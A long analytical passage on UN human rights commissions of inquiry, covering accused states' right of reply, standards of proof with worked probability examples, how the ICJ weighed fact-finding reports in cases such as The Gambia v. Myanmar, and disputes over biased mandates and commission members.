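Goldstone's example shows why an accused state's reply matters. Survivors can describe a shell hitting a house, but they usually can't know what the commander believed was inside. The army holds the drone image, the radio traffic and the orders. If the commander misread the image, Israel's silence in 2009 may have contributed to a wrong finding that the attack was deliberate.

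His colleagues still had good reasons not to accept the new explanation, because it came from the army under investigation and the mission could not examine the image or question the commander. In 2012 Israel's military prosecutors closed the Samouni case without charges. A mistake in one incident also does not explain the other incidents or settle whether the operation's general policy was lawful. Goldstone was probably right that the evidence could have changed some findings, but the published information was not enough to establish how many.

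The dispute also came too late for the UN to handle it well. The mission no longer existed, so its four members could not reopen the inquiry, and the Human Rights Council did not withdraw the report. In its 2015 handbook, OHCHR advises former members to agree on any substantive points with their former colleagues before speaking to the media. That would avoid a public quarrel, but it gives an accused state no way to get a mistake corrected. It would be better to let the state submit new evidence within a fixed period after publication, and for someone other than the original investigators to review it.

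The problem of proving intent arose again in September 2025, when the Council's commission on the Palestinian territory and Israel concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Genocide requires intent to destroy a group, at least in part. Israel had refused to cooperate with this commission too. The commission relied on public statements by Israeli leaders and the pattern of Israel's conduct, and found that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. Israel rejected the report as false.

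Israel had withheld internal orders and records that might have supported or undermined the inference. But it had already answered a similar accusation in public in January 2024, in South Africa's case at the International Court of Justice. Readers can fairly expect the commission to address those arguments, even though Israel did not send them to it, and expect Israel to support its denial with evidence about particular decisions.

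### Whether replies correct errors or cause delay

Shin's and Goldstone's cases suggest that governments sometimes hold information that could correct a report. Neither case shows how often a government would provide it if asked. North Korea and Israel both refused, and people remember these cases partly because something went wrong.

Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war offers better evidence about the effects of sharing drafts. It sent people the passages that criticised them and waited for their replies, a practice called Maxwellisation after Robert Maxwell, the publisher in the *Pergamon Press* case. The inquiry began in 2009 and did not report until 2016, and many politicians blamed this stage for part of the delay. In August 2015 its chair, John Chilcot, answered that the replies had led the inquiry to government documents it had never received, some of which raised new issues. So the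 replies both delayed the report and brought in new evidence. But a UN commission usually can't expect the accused government to look for documents, as a British inquiry can expect of its own government.

The UN could learn more from its own files, since OHCHR's filing plan for commissions has places for working drafts and correspondence with governments. A researcher could compare the draft a government received with the published report, and count how many findings changed because of new evidence and how many only in tone. The researcher could also record how long the government took to reply, whether the commission missed its deadline and whether any witness was harmed.

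Governments that reply may differ from those that refuse, so a low error rate in findings about states that replied would not prove that the replies prevented errors. A commission may also make a finding less accurate by changing it under pressure. The best check would be evidence that neither side had at the time, such as military archives that open later or testimony that survives cross-examination in court. Much of this material is secret now, but UN papers classified as "confidential" become available on request after 20 years.

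If most replies contained only general denials, commissions could rely on questions during the inquiry and keep the comment stage very short. If replies often exposed wrong dates, units or orders, publishing without a comment stage would be hard to justify. Treaty bodies often fix the comment period in advance, which limits the delay in either case. A UN commission could do the same when it adopts its methods of work.

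## How sure a body must be before it finds a violation

Once Norland has replied or missed the deadline, the commission must decide whether the evidence is good enough to find a violation. Suppose it has the two villagers' accounts and a photograph, but according to Norland's logs the artillery unit was sixty kilometres away. The members may think the unit probably fired the shells, but not be certain. Their standard of proof determines whether they write that Norland shelled the market, that it may have done so, or that they could not tell. A state that has received notice, seen the evidence and answered it can still suffer an injustice if the commission condemns it on very little evidence.

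### From suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt

People who investigate states mostly choose from five standards, which the table lists from the least demanding to the most.

| Standard | What the investigators need | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Some reliable evidence that the violation may have occurred, although other explanations remain open | Deciding whom or what to investigate |
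| Reasonable grounds to believe | Reliable information, consistent with other material, that would lead a prudent person to believe it occurred | Most UN inquiries; arrest warrants |
| Balance of probabilities | Evidence that makes the violation more likely than not | Civil cases in English-speaking countries; some UN inquiries |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Strong support, with little credible evidence against it | Serious allegations outside the criminal courts |
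| Beyond reasonable doubt | Evidence that leaves no other reasonable explanation | Criminal convictions |

Reasonable grounds to believe is the hardest of these standards to place. It might be close to the balance of probabilities, since a prudent person who believes something presumably thinks it more likely than not, but criminal lawyers use the phrase for something weaker. At the International Criminal Court, the prosecutor needs a "reasonable basis to proceed" to open an investigation, and the judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a suspect committed a crime to issue an arrest warrant. They need "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. When a UN commission reports reasonable grounds to believe that a state committed atrocities, it is using the court's phrase for the arrest warrant standard, which is two stages short of a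 conviction.

### The wording of five UN inquiries

The Darfur commission of 2005 openly adopted a low standard. It identified people as suspects if reliable material, consistent with other verified circumstances, tended to show that they "may reasonably be suspected" of involvement in a crime. It did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, or even the prima facie case that international prosecutors need for an indictment. Even with this low standard, it concluded that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide, although some individuals might have acted with genocidal intent.

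The Syria commission also started with a standard of reasonable suspicion in 2011, and later moved to reasonable grounds to believe. The later standard required a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, indicating that an incident had occurred. The North Korea commission used a similar standard, but added that the information had to give "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person" reason to believe that the incident or pattern of conduct had occurred. The North Korea commission presented its findings on crimes against humanity as grounds for a criminal investigation.

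The Libya commission used the balance of probabilities in its 2012 report. The 2010 flotilla mission reported "clear evidence to support prosecutions", which means that a prosecutor would have evidence to use, but does not show how likely the members thought a conviction was.

The outcome for Norland could differ under each wording. With two villagers' accounts and a photograph, a commission using the Darfur wording could put the battery's commander on a confidential list of suspects. Under the North Korea wording, it could probably find that Norland's guns had fired on the market. Under the Libya wording, it would have to decide whether the logs or the villagers' accounts were more likely to be true, and it might well make no finding. The balance of probabilities is harder to meet partly because investigators must weigh the state's answer. Under "reasonable grounds", they can more easily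 concentrate on whether the evidence against the state is consistent.

### Wilkinson's four levels

In 2011 diplomats, academics and international officials discussed the standard of proof at a conference in Geneva. Geneva Academy's *The UN Human Rights Council* summarises their view that commissions of inquiry should not use the criminal standard, because commissions do not establish individual guilt, and should start from the balance of probabilities. Several panellists favoured a sliding scale that rose to "overwhelming probability". The summary also records the view that a commission should have clear and convincing evidence before it publicly names anyone, both to protect the person and to avoid accusations of acting politically.

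The participants also thought that a commission with little time might have to use a lower standard because it could not test the facts as rigorously. This is hard to defend, since a six-week deadline is a good reason to make fewer findings but does not make weak evidence stronger. The participants could not decide whether a graver allegation, such as torture, needs more proof or less, and saw merit in both views.

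Stephen Wilkinson, Amélie Larocque and Jonathan Somer then carried out a fuller study for the Geneva Academy, a research centre on the laws of war and human rights. The case studies in *Standards of Proof in Fact Finding* cover temporary UN missions, non-governmental organisations, regional bodies and international experts, all of whom make something like legal judgments about serious violations.

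The resulting report, published in 2014, distinguished four levels and gave each a rough percentage: 40 for reasonable suspicion, 51 for the balance of probabilities, 60 for clear and convincing evidence, and 80 for overwhelming evidence, the highest level. Wilkinson preferred the balance of probabilities as the general standard and advised fact-finders to grade each finding so that readers could see which had stronger support.

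Grading had worked before. El Salvador's truth commission, which the UN set up after the civil war, reported in 1993 and graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. "Sufficient" meant that more evidence supported a finding than contradicted it. The commission found substantial evidence that Colonel René Emilio Ponce had ordered the killing of the Jesuit priest Ignacio Ellacuría in 1989. Readers could see that the commission was confident in this finding, but less confident than in those it based on overwhelming evidence. Investigators of chemical weapons attacks have also graded their findings.

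### What a percentage could mean

The percentages look more exact than they can be. The events of 3 May happened only once, so "60 per cent" can only describe how confident the commission's members are that Norland's guns fired. In principle, one can test such confidence, since an investigator who makes a hundred findings at 60 per cent should be right about sixty times. In practice, almost nobody can check, because the truth about most incidents never comes out. Three commissioners also probably cannot tell whether they are 51 or 60 per cent confident.

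Wilkinson's upper two figures also seem low. C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges in the early 1980s, and their answers averaged about 90 per cent for proof beyond reasonable doubt and about 75 per cent for clear and convincing evidence. If a commission published a hundred findings, each at exactly 80 per cent, it would expect twenty to be wrong, and few people would call the evidence for all hundred overwhelming.

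The percentage thresholds make more sense as judgments about which mistake is worse. Suppose that a false finding does *c* times as much harm as a missed violation, and that the commission thinks the violation has probability *p*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *c* from publishing and *p* from staying silent, so publishing is the better choice when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. A threshold of 60 per cent fits someone who thinks a false finding is one and a half times as harmful as a missed violation, and 80 per cent fits someone who thinks it is four times as harmful. A threshold of 40 per cent fits someone who thinks a missed violation is more harmful than a false finding.

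Disputes about standards are partly disputes about consequences, so legal drafting cannot settle them. But percentages can still help a commission find disagreements among its members. One member might accept that there are "reasonable grounds" because she is 90 per cent sure, and another because he is 45 per cent sure, and nobody would notice the difference until they gave numbers. Ranges would reflect their uncertainty better than single figures. The UN's climate panel similarly defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 per cent.

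### How separate pieces of evidence add up

Bayes' rule shows why commissions look for independent sources. Suppose that one in twenty accusations of this kind is true. Before anyone examines the evidence, the odds that Norland shelled the market are then 1 to 19, a probability of 5 per cent. The commission multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the violation occurred than if it did not.

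A villager says that she saw flashes from the ridge. Perhaps half the people in her position would say this if the guns had fired, and perhaps one in twenty would say it, through a mistake or a lie, if they had not. Her account is therefore ten times as likely if the violation occurred. This raises the odds of a violation from 1:19 to 10:19, or from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent, which is still below Wilkinson's level for reasonable suspicion.

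The commission then obtains a satellite picture of guns on the ridge from a company with no connection to the villager. If the picture is also ten times as likely if there was a violation as if there wasn't, the odds of a violation rise to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84 per cent. Two pieces of evidence can therefore support a confident finding even if each is too weak alone.

Suppose that, instead of the picture, the commission receives a human rights group's report that quotes the same villager. The group would have quoted her whether or not she was right, so its report is equally likely in either case. The commission therefore multiplies the odds by one, and the probability stays at 34 per cent. The same is true if an ambassador then quotes the group, or if a hundred people repost one video. Leiden Guidelines' *Fact Finding Missions* examines when information from electronic devices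 meets the standards that UN inquiries use, and such copying makes that question harder.

Many sources are only partly independent of each other. If the second witness is the villager's sister and they talked about the shelling before either met an investigator, her account might only double the odds. The odds would then be 20 to 19, or a probability of 51 per cent, which barely meets the balance of probabilities.

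Norland's reply enters the calculation in the same way. Suppose the commission has the villager's account and the satellite picture, and Norland sends logs that are four times as likely to exist if its unit did not fire as if it did. The odds that the unit fired fall from 100:19 to 100:76, or about 57 per cent. A commission using the balance of probabilities could still make the finding, but one that required 60 per cent could not.

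The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the commissioners first think Norland is as likely to be guilty as innocent, one villager's evidence raises the probability of guilt to 91 per cent. The same evidence raises it to only 34 per cent if they start at one in twenty. Nobody can say exactly what the right starting point is, which is one reason a member's prior opinions about Norland matter so much.

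A violation may also have several parts. The commission could be 70 per cent sure that Norland fired the shells and 70 per cent sure that, if it did, the commander knew civilians were there. Each part meets the balance of probabilities on its own, but the chance that both are true is 49 per cent, so a knowing attack on civilians falls short of that standard.

This arithmetic helps with the question the Geneva conference left open. In *Re B*, a 2008 child protection case, Britain's House of Lords held that English civil courts have only one standard, the balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation. A judge may need better evidence of an unusual act because it was less probable to begin with. A commission that starts from low odds because atrocities are rare, and then demands a higher probability because they are grave, may be counting the same thing twice. It can justify the higher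 threshold only by the harm a false finding would do. Grave acts are also not always unlikely. If an army has already destroyed ten villages, a commission should not be especially sceptical of an allegation that it destroyed another.

### How the International Court of Justice weighs reports

The International Court of Justice nevertheless demands more proof for graver charges. In *Corfu Channel*, the 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's connivance. The court replied that such a grave charge against a state required more certainty than the evidence provided. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning.

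The ICJ has never set out a clear scale of standards of proof. In *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, Bills (2025) compares the court's cases and finds that it requires "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide, "conclusive" or "convincing" evidence of an unlawful use of force, and "sufficient" evidence in many less sensitive disputes. Bills considers this practice inconsistent and poorly explained, and attributes it mainly to the court's concern for the interests of the states before it, including their sovereignty and reputation. If that is right, the high standard for grave charges partly reflects what accused governments will tolerate, and other bodies should be careful about copying it.

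In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of invading it, abusing civilians and looting its resources. The court said it would be cautious about evidence prepared specially for the case and about material from a single source. It preferred evidence given at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge, and statements against the speaker's own interests. It gave special attention to the Porter Commission, a Ugandan inquiry led by a judge, because its witnesses had faced cross-examination and neither side disputed its credibility.

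The court relied on UN reports for some findings but not others. It found that credible sources agreed closely enough to prove massive human rights violations by Ugandan troops. On other points, it set aside material that was second-hand, uncorroborated or partisan, or that did not contain what Congo claimed it did. It also found convincing evidence that Ugandan officers and soldiers had looted resources, but not that looting was government policy. These two findings require different evidence, and a commission could easily mistake proof of looting for proof of a policy.

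In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the court required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible for it. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide and to punish those responsible, but did not find that Serbia had committed it.

The court explained in that case that it weighs a report by its source, which may be neutral or partisan, the process that produced it, and the character of its contents, such as whether the parties agree on them. It found facts that the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had established at trial highly persuasive, because the defence had been able to contest them. It did not give the same weight to charges that a prosecutor had merely included in an indictment. A report by the Secretary-General on the fall of Srebrenica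 had considerable authority even without a trial, because independent authors had prepared it carefully from a wide range of sources.

A high standard can also help a state that holds the best evidence. Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, and Bosnia asked the court to order full copies. The court refused, partly because Bosnia had plenty of other material. It required conclusive proof of Serbia's role without reading some of the documents most likely to contain it, though nobody can be sure that the missing passages would have changed the result.

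### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In 2019 The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar over its army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia relied heavily on reports by a UN fact-finding mission that Myanmar had not allowed into the country. CNI News' *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards* (2026) reports that at the hearings in January 2026, Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, argued that neither the mission's reports nor the statements it had collected were good enough for the court to consider.

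Myanmar did not dismiss UN reports altogether but proposed a test for weighing them. *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) explains that a report's weight would depend on its source, method, quality and access, and that the UN's name alone would count for nothing. The first three criteria are sensible and close to what the court said in 2007. Access is more troublesome, because it would give governments the kind of veto Kirby warned about after the North Korea inquiry. But Myanmar did not have to prove the mission wrong. Just Security noted before the judgment that the court would examine the reports for itself even where Myanmar had not challenged them.

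On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Keitner's *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) points out that this was the first time the court had found a state responsible for committing that crime. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment".

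In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice kept its "fully conclusive" standard of proof. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, considers this practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). By his account, the court was somewhat cautious about the findings of the fact-finding mission on Myanmar because the mission had used only "reasonable grounds to believe". But the court judged the mission's methods rigorous, and on the whole thought its reports more credible than similar sources in earlier cases.

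The court gave considerable weight to material from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for criminal cases and works to the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to the IIMM's *ICJ*, the IIMM gave both sides 40 detailed witness statements and nine analytical reports, among other material. It shared only material that its sources had agreed to release and that it considered safe to share, and it removed identifying details where necessary. The judges also heard three witnesses and an expert called by The Gambia, and one witness called by Myanmar. The IIMM's evidence was still useful in court under a very demanding standard, even with these protections for sources.

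In 2018 the mission called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative and counted at least 392 villages that the campaign had wholly or partly destroyed. The court found both figures supported, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. But it held by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide, and it did not find conclusive proof that Myanmar had imposed measures intended to prevent Rohingya births.

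The judges disagreed mainly about intent. Governments seldom write down an intent to destroy a group, so a court usually has to infer it from what the army did. The court accepts that inference only if it is the only reasonable one. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) distinguishes this rule from the standard of proof, which people often confuse with it. A judge could be certain that soldiers burned a village and killed its inhabitants, and still think the soldiers might have wanted to drive the survivors out rather than destroy the group.

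The six dissenting judges took roughly that position. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations, but considered forced displacement and collective punishment reasonable explanations for them. The majority was "fully convinced" of genocidal intent. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg 2026) notes that the judges agreed that an army can have several aims at once, so proof that it wanted to expel people does not rule out an intent to destroy them. Klamberg argues that courts need a way to test whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocide.

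The dissenters also accused the majority of keeping the old standard in words while weakening it in practice. Writing in EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic partly accepts this as a description, because the court assessed the evidence more flexibly than before, but he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. The judges split nine to six on the same evidence under the same standard, so even a demanding standard evidently leaves a lot to judgment.

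### The proof behind the 2025 genocide finding

The UN commission that accused Israel of genocide in Gaza in September 2025 used a different standard, "reasonable grounds". But it also borrowed the court's rule that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, and the two are hard to reconcile.

The International Criminal Court had already faced this problem in the case of Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president. In 2009 its judges left genocide out of the first arrest warrant because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The appeal judges held in 2010 that this was the wrong test for a warrant because it amounted to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. A second warrant that July included genocide. By the same reasoning, a commission that actually excludes every other reasonable explanation has applied a much stricter standard than reasonable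 grounds to intent. But it may still have used the lower standard for the underlying facts, such as who destroyed a particular building and why, and its inference about intent cannot be more certain than those facts.

The International Court of Justice would require fully conclusive evidence of the acts, Israel's responsibility for them, and the intent. If it treated the commission's report as it treated the reports on Myanmar, it would be cautious about the standard of proof and examine how the commission established each fact. It would also hear Israel's case directly. The commission regarded several statements by Israeli leaders as direct evidence of intent. Judges would probably want to know what each speaker meant, what authority the speaker had, and whether the army acted on the statements.

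The commission relied partly on the destruction of Gaza's largest fertility clinic to find that Israel had imposed measures intended to prevent births. To make the same finding, the court would need conclusive proof of the attack's purpose as well as its effects. The court did not find this type of act proved against Myanmar, although the facts there were quite different.

Alternative explanations also matter more in Gaza. Milanovic writes in EJIL: Talk! that most of the Rohingya victims were already in the hands of Myanmar's soldiers, and that nobody could plausibly attribute their deaths to attacks on military targets. Most deaths in Gaza occurred during hostilities, so Israel can argue that its forces were trying to hit Hamas, the armed group that attacked Israel in October 2023. The court held in Myanmar's case that a killing need not break the laws of war to count as an act of genocide,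 but compliance with those laws may bear on intent. The judgment also makes it harder to answer a charge of genocide just by pointing to a military aim, because genocide and a military aim can coexist.

South Africa's case against Israel is still before the court. If it fails, the commission may still have applied its own standard correctly, because evidence can give a prudent person reason to believe something without fully convincing a judge. But most people who read that "the UN has found genocide" will not know that the court requires stronger proof than the commission does, and critics can reasonably say that the commission should have done more to tell them.

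### Whether an openly stated low standard is good enough

Defenders of a low standard point out that someone has to report a suspected violation before the proof is complete. In 2018 the mission on Myanmar said there was enough information to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide, but it did not announce that the state had committed genocide. The Human Rights Council created the IIMM that September, and the court relied on the IIMM's evidence eight years later. If the mission had waited until it was fully convinced, it might have published nothing, and investigators might have reached many of the witnesses too late.

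A high standard can also reward obstruction, since a government that keeps its records secret can make conclusive proof nearly impossible. If the commission states which standard it used, readers can discount the findings accordingly. On this view, a commission that reports reasonable grounds to believe a violation occurred is accurately reporting what its investigators know.

Reports rarely repeat the qualification with each finding. A commission may explain its standard of proof once, in a chapter on methods, and then write hundreds of sentences that state flatly what the army did. Journalists quote those sentences without the qualification. Later investigators cite the report, and anyone who counts their citations as independent confirmation will become more confident without any new evidence.

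Official users of fact-finding reports are not always clearer about how they weigh them. When the International Criminal Court's prosecutor asked in July 2019 to investigate crimes against the Rohingya, nearly 500 of the request's 775 footnotes cited reports by fact-finding bodies or civil society groups. The judges authorised the investigation without explaining how they had assessed the reliability of those reports. That did limited harm, since opening an investigation requires only a low standard of proof. Sanctions are more worrying, because a government may punish Norland based on findings that the fact-finders meant only to justify further inquiry.

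A low standard also makes the right of reply less valuable. In the worked example, Norland's logs cut the probability from 84 per cent to 57. If the commission needs only 40 per cent, it can take the logs seriously and still publish the same finding.

Choosing a standard of proof is difficult partly because commissions have more than one task. OHCHR describes them as creating a historical record and providing a basis for further investigations. Reasonable suspicion is enough to support further investigations, or to urge a state to preserve its records or protect people in danger, because a mistake there is fairly easy to correct. It is not enough for a historical record, which people may quote for decades. Before stating as fact that Norland shelled the market, a commission should weigh Norland's answer and at least find it more likely than not that Norland did so.

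Wilkinson's grades would let a commission do both in one report, provided it put each grade in the same sentence as its finding. Norland's ambassador would quote the weakest grade and ignore the strongest. But the ambassador will attack the report anyway, and a commission that has already marked its uncertain findings can better defend the rest. In the market case, the commission could write that it suspects the unit on the ridge but has not established that the unit fired, and ask Norland for the battery's ammunition records.

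## Who may investigate and who chooses them

Investigators can apply the same standard of proof to the same evidence and still disagree, because they start with different opinions of the accused state. In the market example, one villager's account could nearly convince a commissioner who began undecided but leave a sceptical one doubtful. An accused government therefore has good reason to care who investigates, and often criticises the investigators before it disputes their evidence.

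### Three kinds of bias

A commission member is biased if she has already made up her mind about Norland or prefers its neighbour. A mandate is biased if it assumes that Norland shelled the market, or covers Norland's guns but not the neighbour's. The choice of states is biased if the Human Rights Council investigates Norland and ignores a worse offender with more allies.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. The Council could replace a hostile commissioner with a fair judge, but the judge would still produce a one-sided report if the mandate covered only Norland's shelling. If the Council then extended the mandate to both armies, Norland could still ask why nobody was investigating a third country whose army had shelled twenty markets.

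Biased members and mandates can make a finding wrong. Choosing in a biased way which states to investigate is unfair, but it doesn't in itself affect whether a finding is true, because whether Norland shelled the market doesn't depend on what other armies have done. The natural remedy is to investigate the other armies too and keep the finding about Norland. But a government that feels singled out is more likely to withhold its records, which can make the report less accurate.

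### Which states the Council investigates

Harwood quotes a 2010 expert paper that called the Council "at least as partial, political, selective and confrontational as its predecessor". Chris Sidoti, an Australian human rights lawyer, wrote the paper with three others and later joined the Council's commission on the Palestinian territory and Israel.

Yemen shows how a powerful government can keep an inquiry from starting. In 2015 the Netherlands proposed that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) investigate the war there, in which Saudi Arabia was bombing one side. The Dutch withdrew the proposal after apparent Saudi pressure, and the Council adopted a Saudi-led text on technical assistance. A second attempt failed in 2016. In 2017 the two camps compromised on a group of experts who reported to the High Commissioner instead of the Council, and in 2021 the Council voted 21 to 18 against renewing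 it. A year later it voted 19 to 17 against debating OHCHR's report on China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

Israel is the only country whose conduct has its own permanent item on the Council's agenda. States under investigation can help choose whom the Council investigates next. Burundi, which a Council commission has investigated, won a second consecutive term on the Council in October 2026. Pousadela notes in *The UN Human Rights Council at 20* (2026) that Burundi's government has used killings, disappearances and torture to silence its critics.

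Not every choice fits this pattern. The Council created the North Korea commission after its special rapporteur had reviewed more than 60 UN documents on abuses there and recommended an inquiry. It created the Burundi commission because independent experts had asked for one. Harwood concludes that nobody can dismiss these decisions as bias. The Council might reduce bias by normally waiting for such a recommendation before it votes, but experts cannot make it act on a recommendation against a popular government.

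The Security Council is no more even-handed, because its five permanent members can veto inquiries into themselves and their allies. Yet it attracts less criticism for selectivity. The legal scholars Michelle Farrell and Ben Murphy, whom Harwood cites, think this is because people have come to accept the great powers' privileges as normal. China, a permanent member, also complains of selective treatment. In Bergsmo and Stahn's book, Mads Andenæs treats such complaints as a reason for stricter professional standards. Those standards would make the findings harder to dismiss but would not change who gets investigated.

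### How a mandate can prejudge the result

According to Harwood, all the UN mandates accused of bias for naming only one party to a conflict concerned Israel. The Council has gradually changed the wording of its mandates.

| Inquiry | Whose conduct the mandate covered | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 2006 | Israel's | Lebanon |
| Gaza, 2009 (resolution) | Israel's | Occupied Palestinian Territory |
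| Gaza, 2009 (president's letters) | Anyone's | Anywhere connected with the Gaza operations |
| Gaza, 2014 | Anyone's | Occupied Palestinian Territory |
| Palestinian territory and Israel, 2021 | Anyone's | Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel |

The 2014 text named no party, but the area it covered left out Israel, where rockets fired from Gaza land. A literal reading would therefore have excluded most of the harm to Israelis. The commission's members avoided this by interpreting their mandate to include attacks on Israel. The European Union's members on the Council had abstained because they thought the text prejudged the outcome.

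The mandate for the 2009 Gaza mission needed larger changes. In January 2009 the Council asked for an investigation of violations "by the occupying Power, Israel, against the Palestinian people". Mary Robinson, a former High Commissioner for Human Rights, declined to lead it because she considered the mandate one-sided. Richard Goldstone accepted only after the Council's president, Martin Uhomoibhi, had agreed to broaden the mandate. Uhomoibhi's letters of appointment, which OHCHR quotes, covered all violations anyone might have committed in connection with the fighting, "whether before, during or after" it.

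The mission therefore investigated Palestinian rocket fire as well as Israel's attacks. In 2006 the Lebanon commission had felt unable to investigate both sides without taking over the Council's powers. In 2009 the Council's president made that decision for the investigators, which was probably better than letting them rewrite their own instructions. Critics answered that a president's letters cannot amend a Council resolution. Israel did not take part. The mission reported that both sides had committed war crimes, but the Council drafted a resolution that criticised only Israel. Goldstone objected publicly to the draft but could not get the Council to treat the report even-handedly.

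A mandate that prejudges guilt is harder to identify. The Council asked the North Korea commission to investigate "the systematic, widespread and grave violations of human rights" there, and so assumed that such violations existed. Harwood argues that this need not be wrongful, because the Council has to recognise an emergency before it can respond to one, and in this case it had ten years of reports to rely on.

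Still, a mandating body can usually acknowledge an emergency without prejudging the findings. In 2004 the Security Council asked its Darfur commission to investigate "reports of violations" and to determine whether acts of genocide had occurred. This wording allowed the commission to find that the government had no policy of genocide without contradicting the Council. A commission on Norland could likewise be asked to investigate "reports that artillery struck a market on 3 May" without depriving the victims of anything they need.

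The dates a mandate covers can also make it one-sided. Burundi's Hutu and Tutsi communities have both suffered massacres. A UN inquiry in the 1990s examined the killings of 1993 and called them genocide. In 2005 a UN mission reported that many Burundians thought this account partial because it left out massacres in other years, including 1972. Burundi's government made the same argument in 2017 when it refused to cooperate with the Council's commission, asking why the UN cared only about crimes since 2015. The question was fair, but it didn't rebut the evidence about 2015.

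### Four disputes over members

Christine Chinkin, a British professor of international law, joined the 2009 Gaza mission a few months after signing a letter in the Sunday Times. The signatories called Israel's operation in Gaza an act of aggression, and the headline called the bombardment a war crime. UN Watch, a Geneva group that often defends Israel at the UN, asked her to withdraw that August. Chinkin answered that the letter concerned Israel's right to go to war, while the mission would examine how the two sides had fought. The mission added that it was not a judicial body. Goldstone conceded that the letter could have disqualified her if the mission had been a court.

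Chinkin stayed, and the Council took no action. But the letter had also accused Israel of collectively punishing Gaza's population, which was a question for the mission. A better defence of her was that the signatories had also condemned Hamas's rockets. She later criticised the Council's one-sided mandates, and Harwood quotes her as saying they suggest a lack of "political sensibility".

The Canadian law professor William Schabas became chair of the next Gaza inquiry on 11 August 2014 (UN Human Rights Council, *President of Human Rights Council Appoints Members of Commission of Inquiry*, 2014). Israel protested the next day, citing his past remarks about its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Schabas had said he would like to see Netanyahu in the dock at the International Criminal Court. He replied that he would put his opinions aside, and the Council kept him.

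In January 2015 Israel complained that Schabas had been paid $1,300 for a legal opinion he wrote for the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in 2012. Schabas said that he had given similar advice to many governments and organisations, and that nobody had asked him about such work before his appointment. He resigned on 2 February so that the dispute would not distract from the inquiry. Mary McGowan Davis, an American former judge who was already a member, replaced him as chair.

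Writing for the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, Alan Baker, a former legal adviser to Israel's foreign ministry, accused Schabas of concealing the contract and called everything the commission had done under him "flawed and suspect". That seems too sweeping, because the commission had two other members and a professional staff, and McGowan Davis could recheck any evidence she doubted. But no rule required her to, and a state in Israel's position had no way to find out whether she did.

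In the third case, the Council itself seems to have raised the complaint. It announced in May 2017 that the Indian lawyer Indira Jaising would lead the fact-finding mission on Myanmar. That month Al Jazeera quoted her as saying the Rohingya faced the risk of genocide. In July the Council's president replaced her with Marzuki Darusman, an Indonesian lawyer who had served on the North Korea commission. The public announcement gave no reason. An unnamed UN official told reporters that Jaising had agreed to step down after the president raised concerns about her comments, and that even perceived bias would undermine the mission. Myanmar still refused to let the mission in.

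Miloon Kothari, an Indian expert on housing rights, was a member of the commission on the Palestinian territory and Israel when he said in a July 2022 podcast interview that the "Jewish lobby" largely controlled social media. He also questioned why Israel was even a member of the UN. Israel called on the Council to disband the commission, and the United States and many other governments condemned the remarks as antisemitic.

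The commission's chair, Navi Pillay, replied that critics had deliberately taken Kothari's words out of context. The Council's president disagreed and suggested that Kothari clarify his remarks publicly. In August Kothari apologised for the phrase about social media, calling it incorrect, inappropriate and insensitive, and said that he had not meant to question Israel's existence. He remained on the commission for another three years.

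The outcomes don't match the strength of the complaints. Jaising lost her position after warning of a danger without saying who was guilty. Chinkin stayed although she had publicly judged the operation she was about to investigate, and Kothari stayed although he had offended the people of one party during the inquiry. Schabas kept his position despite the complaint about his opinions, then resigned over a small payment. The Council may have become stricter between 2009 and 2017, as Harwood suggests, but Kothari's case shows that any change did not last or did not apply to everyone.

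### The Palestinian territory commission from 2021 to 2026

The president of the UN Human Rights Council appointed the commission's first members, Pillay, Kothari and Sidoti, in July 2021 (UN Human Rights Council, 2021). The commission's mandate covers alleged violations on both sides and has no end date. The Council also asked it to investigate the "root causes" of the conflict, "including systematic discrimination and repression". A lawyer for Israel could object that this wording assumes the discrimination exists.

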